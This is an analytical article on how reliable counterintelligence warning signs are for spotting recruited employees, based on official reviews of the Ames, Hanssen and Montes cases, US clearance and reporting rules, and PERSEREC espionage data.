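# Counterintelligence warning signs of a recruited employee and how reliable they are

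## What a warning sign is and where the evidence comes from

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. One of its hardest cases is the recruited employee, who has legitimate access to an organisation's secrets but secretly works for a foreign intelligence service, usually under a handler, the foreign officer who directs and pays the spy. Guards, passwords and background checks offer limited protection because the employee has already passed them. Security agencies therefore ask staff to watch for warning signs in one another. A warning sign, called an "indicator" in official texts, is an observable fact about a person that security officials believe is more common among spies than among their colleagues. The standard ones are unreported foreign contacts, heavy debt or money with no visible source, unusual access to data, and changes in attitude or conduct.

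The evidence on these signs' reliability is uneven. It is very detailed for a handful of notorious American spies, thinner for a couple of hundred others, and almost nonexistent for the innocent people who worked beside them.

### Recruits and volunteers

The term "recruited employee" covers both people who volunteered to a foreign service and people the service sought out. In the two best-known American cases, the employees volunteered.

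Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years, mostly in the directorate that runs its agents abroad. In 1985 he volunteered to spy for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and he spied for it and its Russian successor until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He admitted giving up nearly every Soviet agent of the CIA he knew of, and the Soviets and Russians may have paid him about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

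Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent from 1976 to 2001 and spent most of that time on Soviet counterintelligence. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces three periods when he spied for Moscow, in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. He volunteered to the KGB in 1985. Over the years he exposed American plans for nuclear war and dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviet authorities executed.

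A friend, Marta Velázquez, introduced Ana Montes to Cuban intelligence before Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Montes worked there as a Cuba analyst and spied for Havana from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Among much else, she gave Cuba the identities of American undercover officers.

Volunteers are the majority in the wider record too. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, using a database kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research unit. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited three-fifths of that 40%, and family or friends recruited the rest. The textbook story, in which a foreign officer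 spots an employee and patiently wins them over, therefore fits roughly a quarter of the 67.

A recruit may go through months of lunches and favours with a foreign acquaintance before handing over anything, and colleagues might notice this. A volunteer may need only one letter or visit, and Herbig found that volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy. Warning signs that depend on a foreigner cultivating the employee will tend to miss volunteers, at least until the spying is under way.

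### What the official lists contain

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common security rules across the US government, issued the two central lists. ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4, governs who may hold a security clearance, the permission to see classified information. It has 13 headings: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each heading sets out a general concern, conditions that may disqualify a person, and conditions that may ease the concern. Under finances, inability to pay debts and a standard of living that known legal income cannot explain both count against someone. A debt that arose from a medical emergency may be excused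 if the person dealt with it responsibly, and proof that unexplained wealth came from a lawful source may resolve that concern.

Adjudicators, the officials who decide who can hold a security clearance, must weigh the whole person and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A weak sign can therefore be enough to refuse a clearance, but the same sign may be of little use for finding a spy among people who already have one.

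ODNI's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or SEAD 3, covers what cleared staff must tell their agency. They must report their own private foreign travel (normally in advance), any unofficial contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing ties to foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. Casual public contact is exempt. People with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, debts more than 120 days overdue, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, including inheritances.

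The part of SEAD 3 on colleagues is shorter and much vaguer. Staff must report a colleague's unwillingness to follow rules, "unexplained affluence or excessive indebtedness", alcohol abuse, drug misuse, crime, misuse of government property or computers, and mental health problems that might affect the protection of secrets. A final item covers any activity that raises doubts about the colleague's clearance, so much of what gets reported depends on the observer's temperament.

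Private contractors with clearances have come under the same reporting rules since a federal regulation took effect in February 2021, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees their security. For their staff there is a pamphlet, DCSA's *Reporting the Threat*. Its examples include:

- storing classified material at home, or copying it without permission;
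- volunteering for assignments beyond one's normal duties in order to widen access;
- password cracking, and encrypted files that nobody can account for;
- undisclosed visits to foreign diplomatic buildings, and trips abroad that the person could not afford;
- expensive purchases beyond the person's income, and the sudden repayment of large debts.

The same pamphlet has entries on denial-of-service attacks and intrusions into travellers' hotel rooms. Outsiders do these things to a company and its staff, so they are not evidence about any employee's loyalty. DCSA also cautions that its lists are not complete. Organisations outside the classified world can get separate advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a new edition of its guide with fresh case studies in September 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat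 Mitigation Guide*.

### Four things that the lists mix

These lists set side by side facts that bear on spying in quite different ways.

| Kind of fact | Examples | Bearing on spying |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Heavy debt; a relative abroad whom a foreign government could threaten | Supplies a motive or a means of pressure. Most people with one never spy. |
| Sign of spying | Cash with no known source; repeated searches of files outside the job | Spying can produce it, and so can other causes, such as a private windfall or plain curiosity. |
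| Breach of a rule | An unreported trip abroad; classified papers at home | Establishes that the person broke the rule. The reason remains open. |
| Proof | A message to a handler; secret documents in a parcel left for one | Has hardly any innocent explanation. |

SEAD 3's phrase about affluence and indebtedness mixes a vulnerability with a possible sign of spying. Debt may come before spying and help to cause it, while unexplained money comes afterwards. An employee whose debts suddenly disappear is no longer vulnerable because of them, but is now suspicious. PERSEREC's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a handbook for the officials who decide on clearances, covers affluence and debt in separate chapters, which is sounder.

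Dates help to distinguish breaches and vulnerabilities from signs of spying. In late 1982 Ames met Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian cultural attaché, in Mexico City. As their affair grew serious he did not report it, though CIA regulations required him to. That was a breach and arguably a vulnerability, but it cannot have been a sign of spying, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's chronology dates the start of his spying to April 1985. The same fact can also be both a breach and a sign, as when an employee flies abroad to meet a handler and does not report the trip. The record would look the same if the employee had only forgotten to file the form.

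Lists of warning signs include little that would prove an employee is spying. Proof tends to come from investigators or from a source inside the foreign intelligence service. In late 2000, the FBI concluded that Robert Hanssen was a spy after it received information identifying him, not because a colleague had checked his behavior against a list.

### How officials drew up the lists, and whether anyone has tested them

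The clearance guidelines grew out of presidential orders and official experience. President Eisenhower's order of 1953 named factors that cast doubt on a person and treated their absence as evidence of fitness. President Clinton's order of 1995 called for ten positive qualities, including loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment. ODNI pointed out in a later review of the guidelines that, of the ten, only citizenship can be checked directly. Officials have to infer the other nine from conduct, so the first government-wide guidelines, in 1997, replaced the abstract qualities with observable behaviour. A revision in 2005 changed little, and SEAD 4 kept the same 13 headings but changed the wording beneath them, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017).

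Many of the guidelines are therefore linked to espionage only indirectly, through two inferences. For example, unpaid debt suggests poor self-control, which in turn suggests that a person may not protect secrets, and either inference can be wrong.

ODNI's review, which the contractor ManTech International largely wrote, is the closest thing to a test of the lists as a whole. It examined the 2005 version and defined an indicator of something unseen as a pattern that would be highly unlikely if that thing were absent. Few items on the lists come close to meeting that standard for spying, because debt, drinking and foreign friends are all common among people who are not spies.

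The reviewers allowed three ways to validate an indicator. They looked first for data showing a statistical link. Where they found none, they relied on a large enough body of experience that suggested a link, and where that was lacking too, on an argument that the connection was so basic as to be self-evident. A consultancy in organisational psychology searched the research for them and graded what it found by how closely it related to the subject. Studies of actual security breaches, including espionage, received the top grade, followed by studies of comparable misconduct, such as bad behaviour at work, and then less closely related material, such as personality tests.

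The main finding was a "paucity" of top-grade evidence. The evidence was strongest for financial problems, which the consultants concluded do precede security violations. They also found that past offending predicts later misconduct at work, but found no direct experimental evidence of how much it raises the risk of a security violation. The reviewers commissioned no search for the guidelines on personal conduct and on the handling of protected information. Their reason for omitting the second was that a search would amount to asking whether security infractions matter to security.

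ODNI still judged the guidelines sound in structure and content, and it took the agreement among experienced security officials in its focus groups as an endorsement. That is thin support, because officials can agree for decades about a sign that none of them has been able to check. An outside expert at one of ODNI's sessions remarked that adjudicators need constant feedback and do not get it, because spying cases are so rare. Another asked for the base rate, meaning the share of the group who are spies before anyone considers a sign.

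Espionage is so rare that a random sample of cleared staff would probably contain too few cases for any statistical analysis. *Guidelines for Personnel Security Research* (2012), by government behavioural scientists in the IC Behavioral and Social Sciences Research Group, acknowledges this problem. It treats samples of just over 400 as adequate for most questions, but a sample of that size would very probably contain no spy. It also acknowledges that research in the field often falls short of scientific standards.

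### The post-arrest reviews and the PERSEREC database

The evidence comes from post-arrest reviews rather than experiments. These reviews are official inquiries into how a spy went undetected. The Senate committee's report on Ames relied heavily on an inquiry by the CIA's Inspector General, who drew on some 45,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 300 people, including Ames. For its report on Hanssen, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed more than 368,000 pages, conducted over 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length. The full 674-page report remains classified, but a 31-page summary is public. The DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) covers the Montes case and is public only in redacted form.

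These inquiries are most persuasive when they report that a warning sign was absent, because the investigators had unusual powers, already knew the employee was a spy and were looking for missed warnings. Their finding that Hanssen had no alcohol, drug or gambling problem and did not spend ostentatiously deserves more trust than an anecdote about odd behaviour that colleagues remembered after an arrest.

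The PERSEREC database covers more cases in less detail. The Pentagon set up the centre in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. Its coders work mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, and record each person's background, job, clearance, motive, way into espionage and punishment. They also include people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage is clear. Herbig groups the 209 people by when they began spying: 68 before 1980, 74 during the 1980s and 67 since then. The analysis uses only simple percentages because the data don't support anything more elaborate.

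The database covers more than recruited employees. It also includes people who leaked to the press, such as Edward Snowden, and people who broke export laws. Classic espionage, the passing of national defence information to a foreign government, accounts for 94% and 95% of the two earlier groups but 78% of the most recent one. A quarter of the most recent group passed nothing because the authorities intercepted them first. The data is also incomplete. Education is unknown for 27 of the 67 people in the most recent group, and Herbig notes that open sources are often deliberately vague about counterintelligence details. If no journalist mentioned a warning sign, it may have been absent or just unreported.

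### What the evidence leaves out

All of this evidence concerns spies whom the authorities identified. Herbig has no doubt that other cases remain secret or undiscovered, and those may differ from the known ones. If lavish spending helps to get spies caught, frugal spies are more likely to go undetected. Known spies will then look more extravagant than spies in general, and lavish spending will seem a more reliable sign than it is.

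Hindsight is a separate problem. A reviewer starts with a guilty person and works backwards through a whole career, interviewing colleagues who already know about the guilt. A review like that would turn up a drunken evening, an angry memo or an unexplained absence in most people's careers.

To test a warning sign, reviewers would need to compare spies with innocent colleagues of similar age, rank and posting whose lives had been investigated just as thoroughly. Official reviews rarely include such a comparison. After his arrest, Ames said that many others in the directorate were more serious drinkers than he was. He had reason to play down his drinking, but only a count of drinking among his colleagues could show whether he was wrong. Without that count, his well-documented drinking cannot show how far heavy drinking separates spies from other officers.

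The cases are also old and mostly American. Ames, Hanssen and Montes had all begun spying by the end of 1985. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, observes that earlier research consists largely of single-case studies, mainly of "Anglo-Saxon" cases. Europe now has some larger studies. The Swedish Defence Research Agency examined 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024, 47 of them with links to Russia, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. The researchers used open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists, and they suspect a significant number of cases go unreported, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. The study adds European and more recent cases, but it has the same bias towards spies who were caught.

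### Present, noticed, acted on

The reviews can show whether each sign was present in the case, whether anyone noticed it, and whether anyone acted on it. These questions need separate answers because a "no" means something different for each. The reviews cannot show how many innocent colleagues displayed the same signs, so they cannot establish base rates or false alarm rates.

Hanssen did not spend conspicuously, so even an alert office could not have caught him that way. He did search the FBI's case system for his own name, and the system could record who had looked up what, but nobody reviewed those records unless there was already an allegation against someone. Some of Ames's colleagues did know about his affair in Mexico City, but he filed no report of it.

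## Unreported foreign contacts and travel

Cleared staff may have foreign friends, marry foreigners and travel abroad as long as they tell their security office, so the warning sign is a failure to report. DCSA's pamphlet for contractors therefore lists "unreported" close and continuing contact with a foreign national, including marriage. An employee who reports a Colombian fiancée, for example, gives the security office a name to check and a chance to object. A spy has a stronger motive than most people to deny it that chance, but innocent people also keep quiet because they forget, feel embarrassed or do not think the rule covers them.

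### What staff must report

According to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the reporting rules, staff must normally submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad. Guam and Puerto Rico do not count as foreign, and staff have five business days after returning to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico.

The rule on foreign contacts is harder to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Attention Security Managers and FSOs*, a law firm's summary, lists close continuing ties and any contact with a foreigner that leads to the sharing of personal information, which could include a chat with a stranger on a train. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) questioned whether anyone could report every such contact, and complained that the instructions on the standard clearance questionnaire did not match the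 directive. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, told its staff to report all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts, which is broader than the directive requires. The deadline also causes confusion. Staff must report a contact "as soon as possible". Clearance blogs often quote a five-day limit, but that limit applies to travel, as Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*. Someone who reports a contact late, or not at all, may therefore have relied on an inaccurate summary of the rules.

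Contacts made on duty are a separate matter, and ODNI leaves the rules for those to the head of each agency.

A missing report is also hard to notice. Contractors have more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, who generate thousands of travel reports, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. To notice that one is missing, a security office needs a second record of the trip or meeting, or a colleague who knows about it and speaks up. In the Aldrich Ames case, there was both a second record and a colleague who spoke up.

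### Ames and Rosario Casas

Ames's unreported affair with Rosario Casas in Mexico City broke a second rule, because the CIA prohibited sexual relationships with recruited sources. The colleague who introduced them had recruited Casas as a paid source in October 1982. She sat on the board of the local diplomatic association, as did a KGB officer. Ames's supervisors did nothing about the relationship.

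The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives two dates for when Ames first reported his relationship with Casas. According to the narrative in its report, he told the Office of Security about her in November 1983, shortly before she moved in with him near Washington. According to the report's conclusions, he filed nothing official until April 1984, when he announced that he intended to marry her. His colleagues in Mexico City knew about the relationship before either date.

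After Ames reported the engagement, the CIA gave Casas a polygraph test, which she passed, and interviewed five of her friends and associates. It found nothing against her. The counterintelligence staff still recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he was about to marry a foreigner. The head of the operations directorate agreed, but as far as the records show, nobody carried out the transfer. In its conclusions, the committee dates the recommendation to February 1985, two months before Ames offered his services to the KGB.

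The transfer would have cut off his access to the files on Soviet agents before he had sold anything, though he would have kept whatever he remembered. Both he and Casas later claimed that she learned of the spying only in 1992.

### The lunches with Chuvakhin

In March 1984 Ames began helping a CIA office in Washington that looked for Soviet officials who might become sources. He used a false name and job, and he had permission from that office, the FBI and his immediate supervisor. After about a year his first Soviet contact went home and suggested that Ames continue with Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the embassy.

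On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and asked for Chuvakhin, whom the CIA thought he was assessing as a possible recruit. He also handed the duty officer an envelope addressed to the senior KGB officer there. A month later Chuvakhin gave him $50,000 in cash, and from then on Ames passed documents and collected money at their lunches. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

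Ames's repeated lunches with Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, would have been alarming for most officials, but they were part of his assignment. They looked the same whether he was trying to recruit Chuvakhin or working for the KGB. At first he filed reports on them. A CIA official later testified that Ames had to make the operation look good enough to continue, but not so good that a colleague would want to take it over.

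By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing reports, although he still described some of the meetings orally to the Washington office. The FBI knew that the lunches were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times where the reports were, but it received none, and neither agency pursued the matter. In July 1986 a cable relayed an FBI query about unreported contacts. CIA headquarters replied that Ames had had three brief contacts, which made no progress, and that he would send details from his new post in Rome, but he never sent them.

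The FBI reasonably presumed that Ames was slow with his paperwork. His supervisors in New York had complained about late contact reports in the late 1970s, so he showed this warning sign years before he began spying. Responsibility was also divided. The Washington office oversaw the operation but did not tell Ames's own division that the reports had stopped. Senior managers in that division said afterwards that they had not known about the meetings and would have forbidden them for someone in his job, but they had an interest in saying so.

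Evidence that Ames had concealed contacts remained in two agencies' files for years. In late 1991, a joint CIA and FBI team searched the CIA's records and found the reports Ames had written about his meetings, but FBI headquarters had no record of the meetings. FBI officials did not check the files of their own Washington field office until well into 1992. Those files showed numerous contacts that he had never officially reported. Investigators could then match the dates of meetings to deposits in his bank accounts.

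### Rome and the trips abroad

Ames repeated the method in Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989. His intermediary was Aleksey Khrenkov, a Soviet embassy official. Ames's office knew they met and assumed he was cultivating Khrenkov as a source. Ames reported the early meetings and described Khrenkov as having limited value, but he left many later meetings out of the files. He also met a KGB officer from Moscow three times inside a Soviet compound, arriving crouched in Khrenkov's car with a hat pulled over his face.

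Some colleagues began to doubt that Ames was reporting all his contacts. One of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he was not, but told no senior manager. She described this to the FBI only after his arrest, but a specific act like a database search is easier to believe than a remembered feeling. His supervisor, who knew that he was meeting a Soviet official, apparently never asked him about it. When the CIA reinvestigated Ames in 1991, former colleagues said that he had more contact with Soviet and East European officials in Rome than his work explained. The security officer who assessed the results saw no counterintelligence implications.

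CIA employees also needed approval for any trip abroad, including private ones. Ames carried cash from Rome to his bank in Zurich, and made some of those trips without telling his superiors. Many colleagues knew that he and his wife often went to Switzerland, London and Germany, but they would not necessarily have known that he lacked approval. After he returned to Washington in 1989, he met his handlers only abroad, in Vienna, Caracas and Bogotá. His Colombian in-laws gave him a plausible reason to visit Bogotá. In June 1992, credit card records revealed overseas trips that he had not reported, but investigators had requested those records because they already suspected him over his money.

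### Hanssen, who had little to report

Robert Hanssen gave his colleagues almost no sign of unreported foreign contacts or travel. He first volunteered in 1979 by delivering a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and told the GRU only that he was an FBI agent. When he wrote to the KGB in 1985, he did not mention his earlier spying and called himself "Ramon Garcia". He refused to tell his handlers who he was, and exchanged documents and cash with them mainly through dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect later. His colleagues had no lunches with a handler to notice, and he made no trips to see one that he would have had to report.

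He broke this habit once, in July 1993, when he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building. He said that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia, and held out a package about the FBI's double agents. He had already asked other FBI employees to run computer searches on the officer. The officer refused the package and reported the approach. The Russians, who apparently took it for an official provocation, protested to the US government.

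The FBI learned of Hanssen's contact from the Russians themselves and opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed through the FBI's computer system. The investigation failed to identify him, although the DOJ Office of the Inspector General judged that it could have. When he resumed spying in 1999, he went back to using dead drops and the mail.

Other spies arranged their foreign contacts so that a reporting form could omit them and still look honest. In March 1985, Ana Montes and Marta Velázquez went to Cuba for training by flying to Madrid, then to Prague on false passports, then to Cuba on a second set. A report that listed only Madrid would have been accurate but incomplete.

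An American go-between can serve the same purpose. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman born in Taiwan, collected secrets for a contact in China. One of his sources, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, believed the information was going to Taiwan. Kuo was a naturalised US citizen, so their dinners did not count as contact with a foreign national. Another source, James Fondren, had exchanged emails directly with the man in China while working as a private consultant. After Fondren returned to government work in 2001 and regained a Top Secret clearance, he dealt only with Kuo.

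### How common foreign ties are among known spies

Hanssen's caution was unusual. Among offenders who began in 1990 or later, 57% of the handover methods Herbig found in open sources were in-person meetings and 6% were dead drops. Just under a third of this group's known handover locations were outside the United States, down from about half for those who began before 1980.

The PERSEREC database also records whether each offender had ties abroad. "Connections" here means business or professional relationships or acquaintances. "Cultural ties" includes speaking the language of the family's country of origin at home or belonging to groups focused on that country.

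| Known tie | Began before 1980 (68 people) | Began in the 1980s (74) | Began in 1990 or later (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign relatives | 36 (53%) | 18 (24%) | 31 (46%) |
| Foreign connections | 12 (18%) | 14 (19%) | 39 (58%) |
| Foreign cultural ties | 6 (9%) | 11 (15%) | 34 (51%) |

The figures in the last column cover foreign ties whether or not the person had reported them, so they measure a vulnerability rather than the warning sign itself. There is no matching count for innocent cleared staff. The makeup of the group also affects the figures. A third of the most recent offenders were naturalised citizens, and 22 of those 23 had foreign relatives, as nearly any immigrant would. Of the 44 born in the United States, nine had foreign relatives and 19 had foreign connections. Some of the group had broken export laws, an offence that often involves business abroad.

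A rule that treated foreign relatives as suspicious would flag a large part of the staff in a workplace with many immigrants, such as an AI company.

### When the first contact is online

The FBI is widely known to watch the entrances of the embassies that volunteer spies are most likely to approach, yet volunteers have kept going to them. Of the 56 offenders since 1990 whose route into espionage is known, 13 contacted an embassy and six used the internet, according to Herbig's table, though she gives the internet figure as eight in her text. Only one person used the internet in the 1980s. The data stop in 2015, and the share using the internet has probably grown since.

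When contact happens online, colleagues lose most of the signs they could notice. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman with a Secret clearance, began emailing a jihadist website in London around October 2000. While aboard his ship, he ordered videos from the site, and he praised its cause. A raid on the founder's house later turned up a disk with the classified plan for his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf, and a court sentenced Abujihaad to ten years for disclosing it. He was helping a militant network, but a foreign intelligence service could use the same channel. He did not need to travel or meet anyone in person, but he did leave a trail of messages, which an employer can examine only if they pass through its own systems.

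Online contact also weakens the reporting rule, because the employee may not know who is at the other end. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist, spent three weeks in Belarus in 2011, shortly before he retired, and boasted about the trip on social media. His access to secrets, the destination and his disregard for security guidelines drew the FBI's attention. An undercover agent answered his online advertisement for companionship and courted him online for five months without his realising who she was. The FBI then wrote to him as "Vladimir" from Russia, and he agreed within hours to help. He was sentenced to 30 years for attempted espionage. The trip helped prompt the investigation, so the case gives modest support to travel as a warning sign. But the FBI invented the only Russian contact in the case, so it is not evidence that the trip had anything to do with spying. A foreign service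 could just as easily pose as an American, and an employee who was deceived would have no reason to report the contact.

### When a missing report means something

A missing report is the weakest evidence against people who have many foreign contacts through work or family. They have more to report, so they will forget more, and a spy among them can claim to have forgotten too. A complete file doesn't prove much either, since Ames had authorisation for his first lunches with Chuvakhin and reported them.

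A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence than a missing report, because far fewer innocent people will falsify an answer than will forget a form. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, met a Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he passed her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. His clearance obliged him to disclose foreign contacts, and he listed her but changed her name to a masculine form. Neither forgetfulness nor confusion about the rule can explain that change. However, Bishop was married, with a wife in Utah, and could have lied to hide the affair, so even a deliberate lie falls short of proof.

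Security officers can probably make better use of this sign by checking other records for unreported meetings and trips than by collecting rumours about who has foreign friends. When a record shows one, an officer can ask the employee about that specific date. An employee who forgot to report it can easily correct the file, while a spy must either admit it or tell a lie that the officer can check. In April 1991 a polygraph examiner asked Ames whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners and saw signs of deception, but Ames passed a retest four days later. Neither examiner had a list of his unreported lunches. The list was in the FBI's Washington field office, where nobody looked until the following year.

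## Unexplained wealth and debt

The FBI's files showed that Ames, a CIA officer, had met Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, more often than he reported, though he might have left meetings unreported out of laziness. The files became strong evidence of spying in August 1992, when another CIA officer compared the dates of the meetings with those of Ames's bank deposits. By then the CIA had known for almost three years that Ames was spending far more than it paid him.

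Debt is a possible motive for spying and unexplained wealth a possible result of it, and Ames showed first one and then the other.

### Ames's debts

When Ames separated from his first wife in October 1983, he agreed to pay her $12,600 in monthly instalments and took on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Rosario Casas moved in with him that December, and he soon had a car loan, a personal loan and rising credit card bills. He told the CIA Inspector General that he first considered espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, as a way to get out of debt. In April 1985 he asked the KGB for $50,000, slightly more than the $45,950 he had taken on in the separation.

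Ames may not have been in serious financial trouble. After his arrest he told Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate inquiry, that he had owed perhaps $10,000 to $13,000 on top of his divorce settlement, and that he had been "clearly overreacting". He was recalling the amount nine years later, but the CIA Inspector General also traced his vulnerability to his perception of severe financial problems. A credit report doesn't show how frightened someone is by their debts. Other divorced officers presumably carried similar debts without approaching the Soviet embassy.

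Ames's debts explain only why he began spying. He said he had planned to take a single payment and considered himself finished once he had it. Less than a month later, with no promise of more money, he gave Chuvakhin documents that identified over ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The CIA might have prevented his first visit to the embassy by helping him with his debts in early 1985, but by June that help would have come too late.

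### Cash and a cover story

Ames usually collected between $20,000 and $50,000 at a time. He split the cash into deposits of less than $10,000, because banks had to report larger ones to the government. His two accounts in Zurich, one of them in his mother-in-law's name, took in at least $950,000 during his years in Rome. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him about $1.8 million.

Aldrich Ames let colleagues believe that his wife, Rosario Casas, came from a rich Colombian family and had a share of its business. When the CIA looked into Casas in 1984, before he started spying, some of her friends described her family as prominent and wealthy, but nobody checked its finances in Colombia.

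People in the Rome office noticed how much Ames and his wife were spending. One officer called it "blatantly excessive", and another knew the couple's telephone bills came to $5,000 a month. The office's security officer raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer in Rome, but people there seem to have dropped the matter because they believed his wife was rich. Nobody recorded the concern in his personnel or security file.

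On 1 August 1989, just after returning to Washington, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia. He and his wife told their title insurance agent that the money was inherited from her family. He told close friends that his wife's uncle had bought the house to celebrate the birth of their son. He also had a letter notarized that described the money as a gift from his mother-in-law. Comparing the three accounts would have shown that they conflicted.

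### The tip and the Treasury records

In November 1989 a CIA employee told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. The employee, who knew Ames and his wife well, remembered that he had been short of money before his posting to Rome. The employee also knew that his wife's family was not wealthy and that he had had access to the Soviet cases the CIA lost in 1985 and 1986. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) confirms that the tip explicitly linked his money to those losses.

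A single investigator looked into Ames's finances. He found no record of a mortgage on the house and asked the US Customs Service about large cash transactions. In January 1990 the Treasury Department reported three: a cash deposit of $13,000 in 1985, another of $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 after Ames came home from Rome. Ames had evidently not kept every deposit below the reporting threshold. The two deposits dated from the same years as the lost cases, but the CIA did not think the results particularly significant.

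That month the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody covered for him. When he returned in March, the CIA sent him abroad to interview a source in another case, and in June it sent him to Europe to assess newly opened East German intelligence files. In August the whole team turned to a defector's report, which the CIA eventually judged unreliable. The investigator resumed work on Ames in September and ordered a credit check, which showed nothing unusual. Credit checks mainly reveal trouble with borrowing, so a spy with plenty of cash can pass one easily. But the check did produce a list of local banks where Ames had accounts.

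According to the CIA Inspector General, the agency would have identified Ames at least two years earlier if it had freed this investigator for the work or brought in others. The Inspector General also credited him with starting an inquiry that nobody else in the Counterintelligence Center would have thought of.

### The reinvestigation of 1991

By autumn 1990 the investigators wanted a new background check and polygraph test for Ames, but they decided to wait for his next routine polygraph, due in 1991, so that he would not suspect anything. On 5 December 1990 the investigator sent the CIA's Office of Security a memo describing the tip, the house, the three cash transactions and a Jaguar worth about $49,000. The memo also listed possible innocent explanations, including insurance on his mother's life, his wife's family and loans from the staff credit union.

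The Office of Security checked the credit union. Ames had borrowed $25,000 there towards the Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. The office did not check any other financial institution, and its officials later said they had not known the law allowed them to.

The background check on Ames, which ended on 12 April 1991, was thorough. Former colleagues said that he lived far above a government salary, had paid cash for a house costing over $500,000, and did not try to hide his wealth. One said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy, but then withdrew the remark, saying he did not fit the profile. Another believed that his wife's family had money.

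The security officer who assessed these interviews saw no counterintelligence implications. The investigator thought he had learned nothing new from them and did no follow-up interviews, partly because doing so might have alerted Ames. The interviews did mostly repeat what he knew. He already had ample evidence that Ames was rich but none about where the money came from, and more descriptions of the house from colleagues could not have provided any.

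### Two polygraph tests

Ames took his first polygraph after he began spying on 2 May 1986, and the questions covered financial irresponsibility and secret foreign contacts. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried about being approached in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who read the charts in 1993 concluded that nobody had resolved the reaction. They also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets, which the CIA examiner had missed.

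Ames's polygraph test in April 1991 should have been harder, because the CIA now had specific facts to ask about. The examiner and his supervisor knew there was some question about Ames's money, but neither recalled seeing the December memo. The background check results reached the Office of Security on the day of the test, too late to help. The Counterintelligence Center also wanted the test to look routine, so nobody planned questions about the house or the deposits.

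Before the test began, Ames volunteered that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law, and that he had property in Colombia and some lucrative investments. The examiner then asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames said no and showed no reaction. The question was suited to detecting debt, but by 1991 Ames had unexplained wealth instead. His answer about foreign contacts led to the retest four days later, which he passed. The retest did not cover money again. The first examiner wrote in the file that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

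Both examiners told the CIA Inspector General that detailed information about Ames's finances could have significantly changed how they tested him. Other CIA polygraph examiners said Ames passed because the friendly atmosphere of the sessions left him with too little fear of detection. Passing the test made investigators less suspicious of him, even though nobody had tested his explanation for the money.

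Ames had expected to be asked directly about his spending. He said the question would not have alarmed him much in a routine reinvestigation, and he had the gift letter ready. The letter might have satisfied a careless interviewer, but asking which bank the gift came from would have led back to his own account at Credit Suisse in Zurich.

### The check in Bogotá

In July 1991 the CIA finally sent an officer to Bogotá to find out about the family of Aldrich Ames's wife. The officer, who had very little information to go on, reported on 31 July that the family was well known, politically connected and financially stable. The officer also reported that the family owned a property and trading company and had once donated land worth several million dollars for a soccer field and sports arena.

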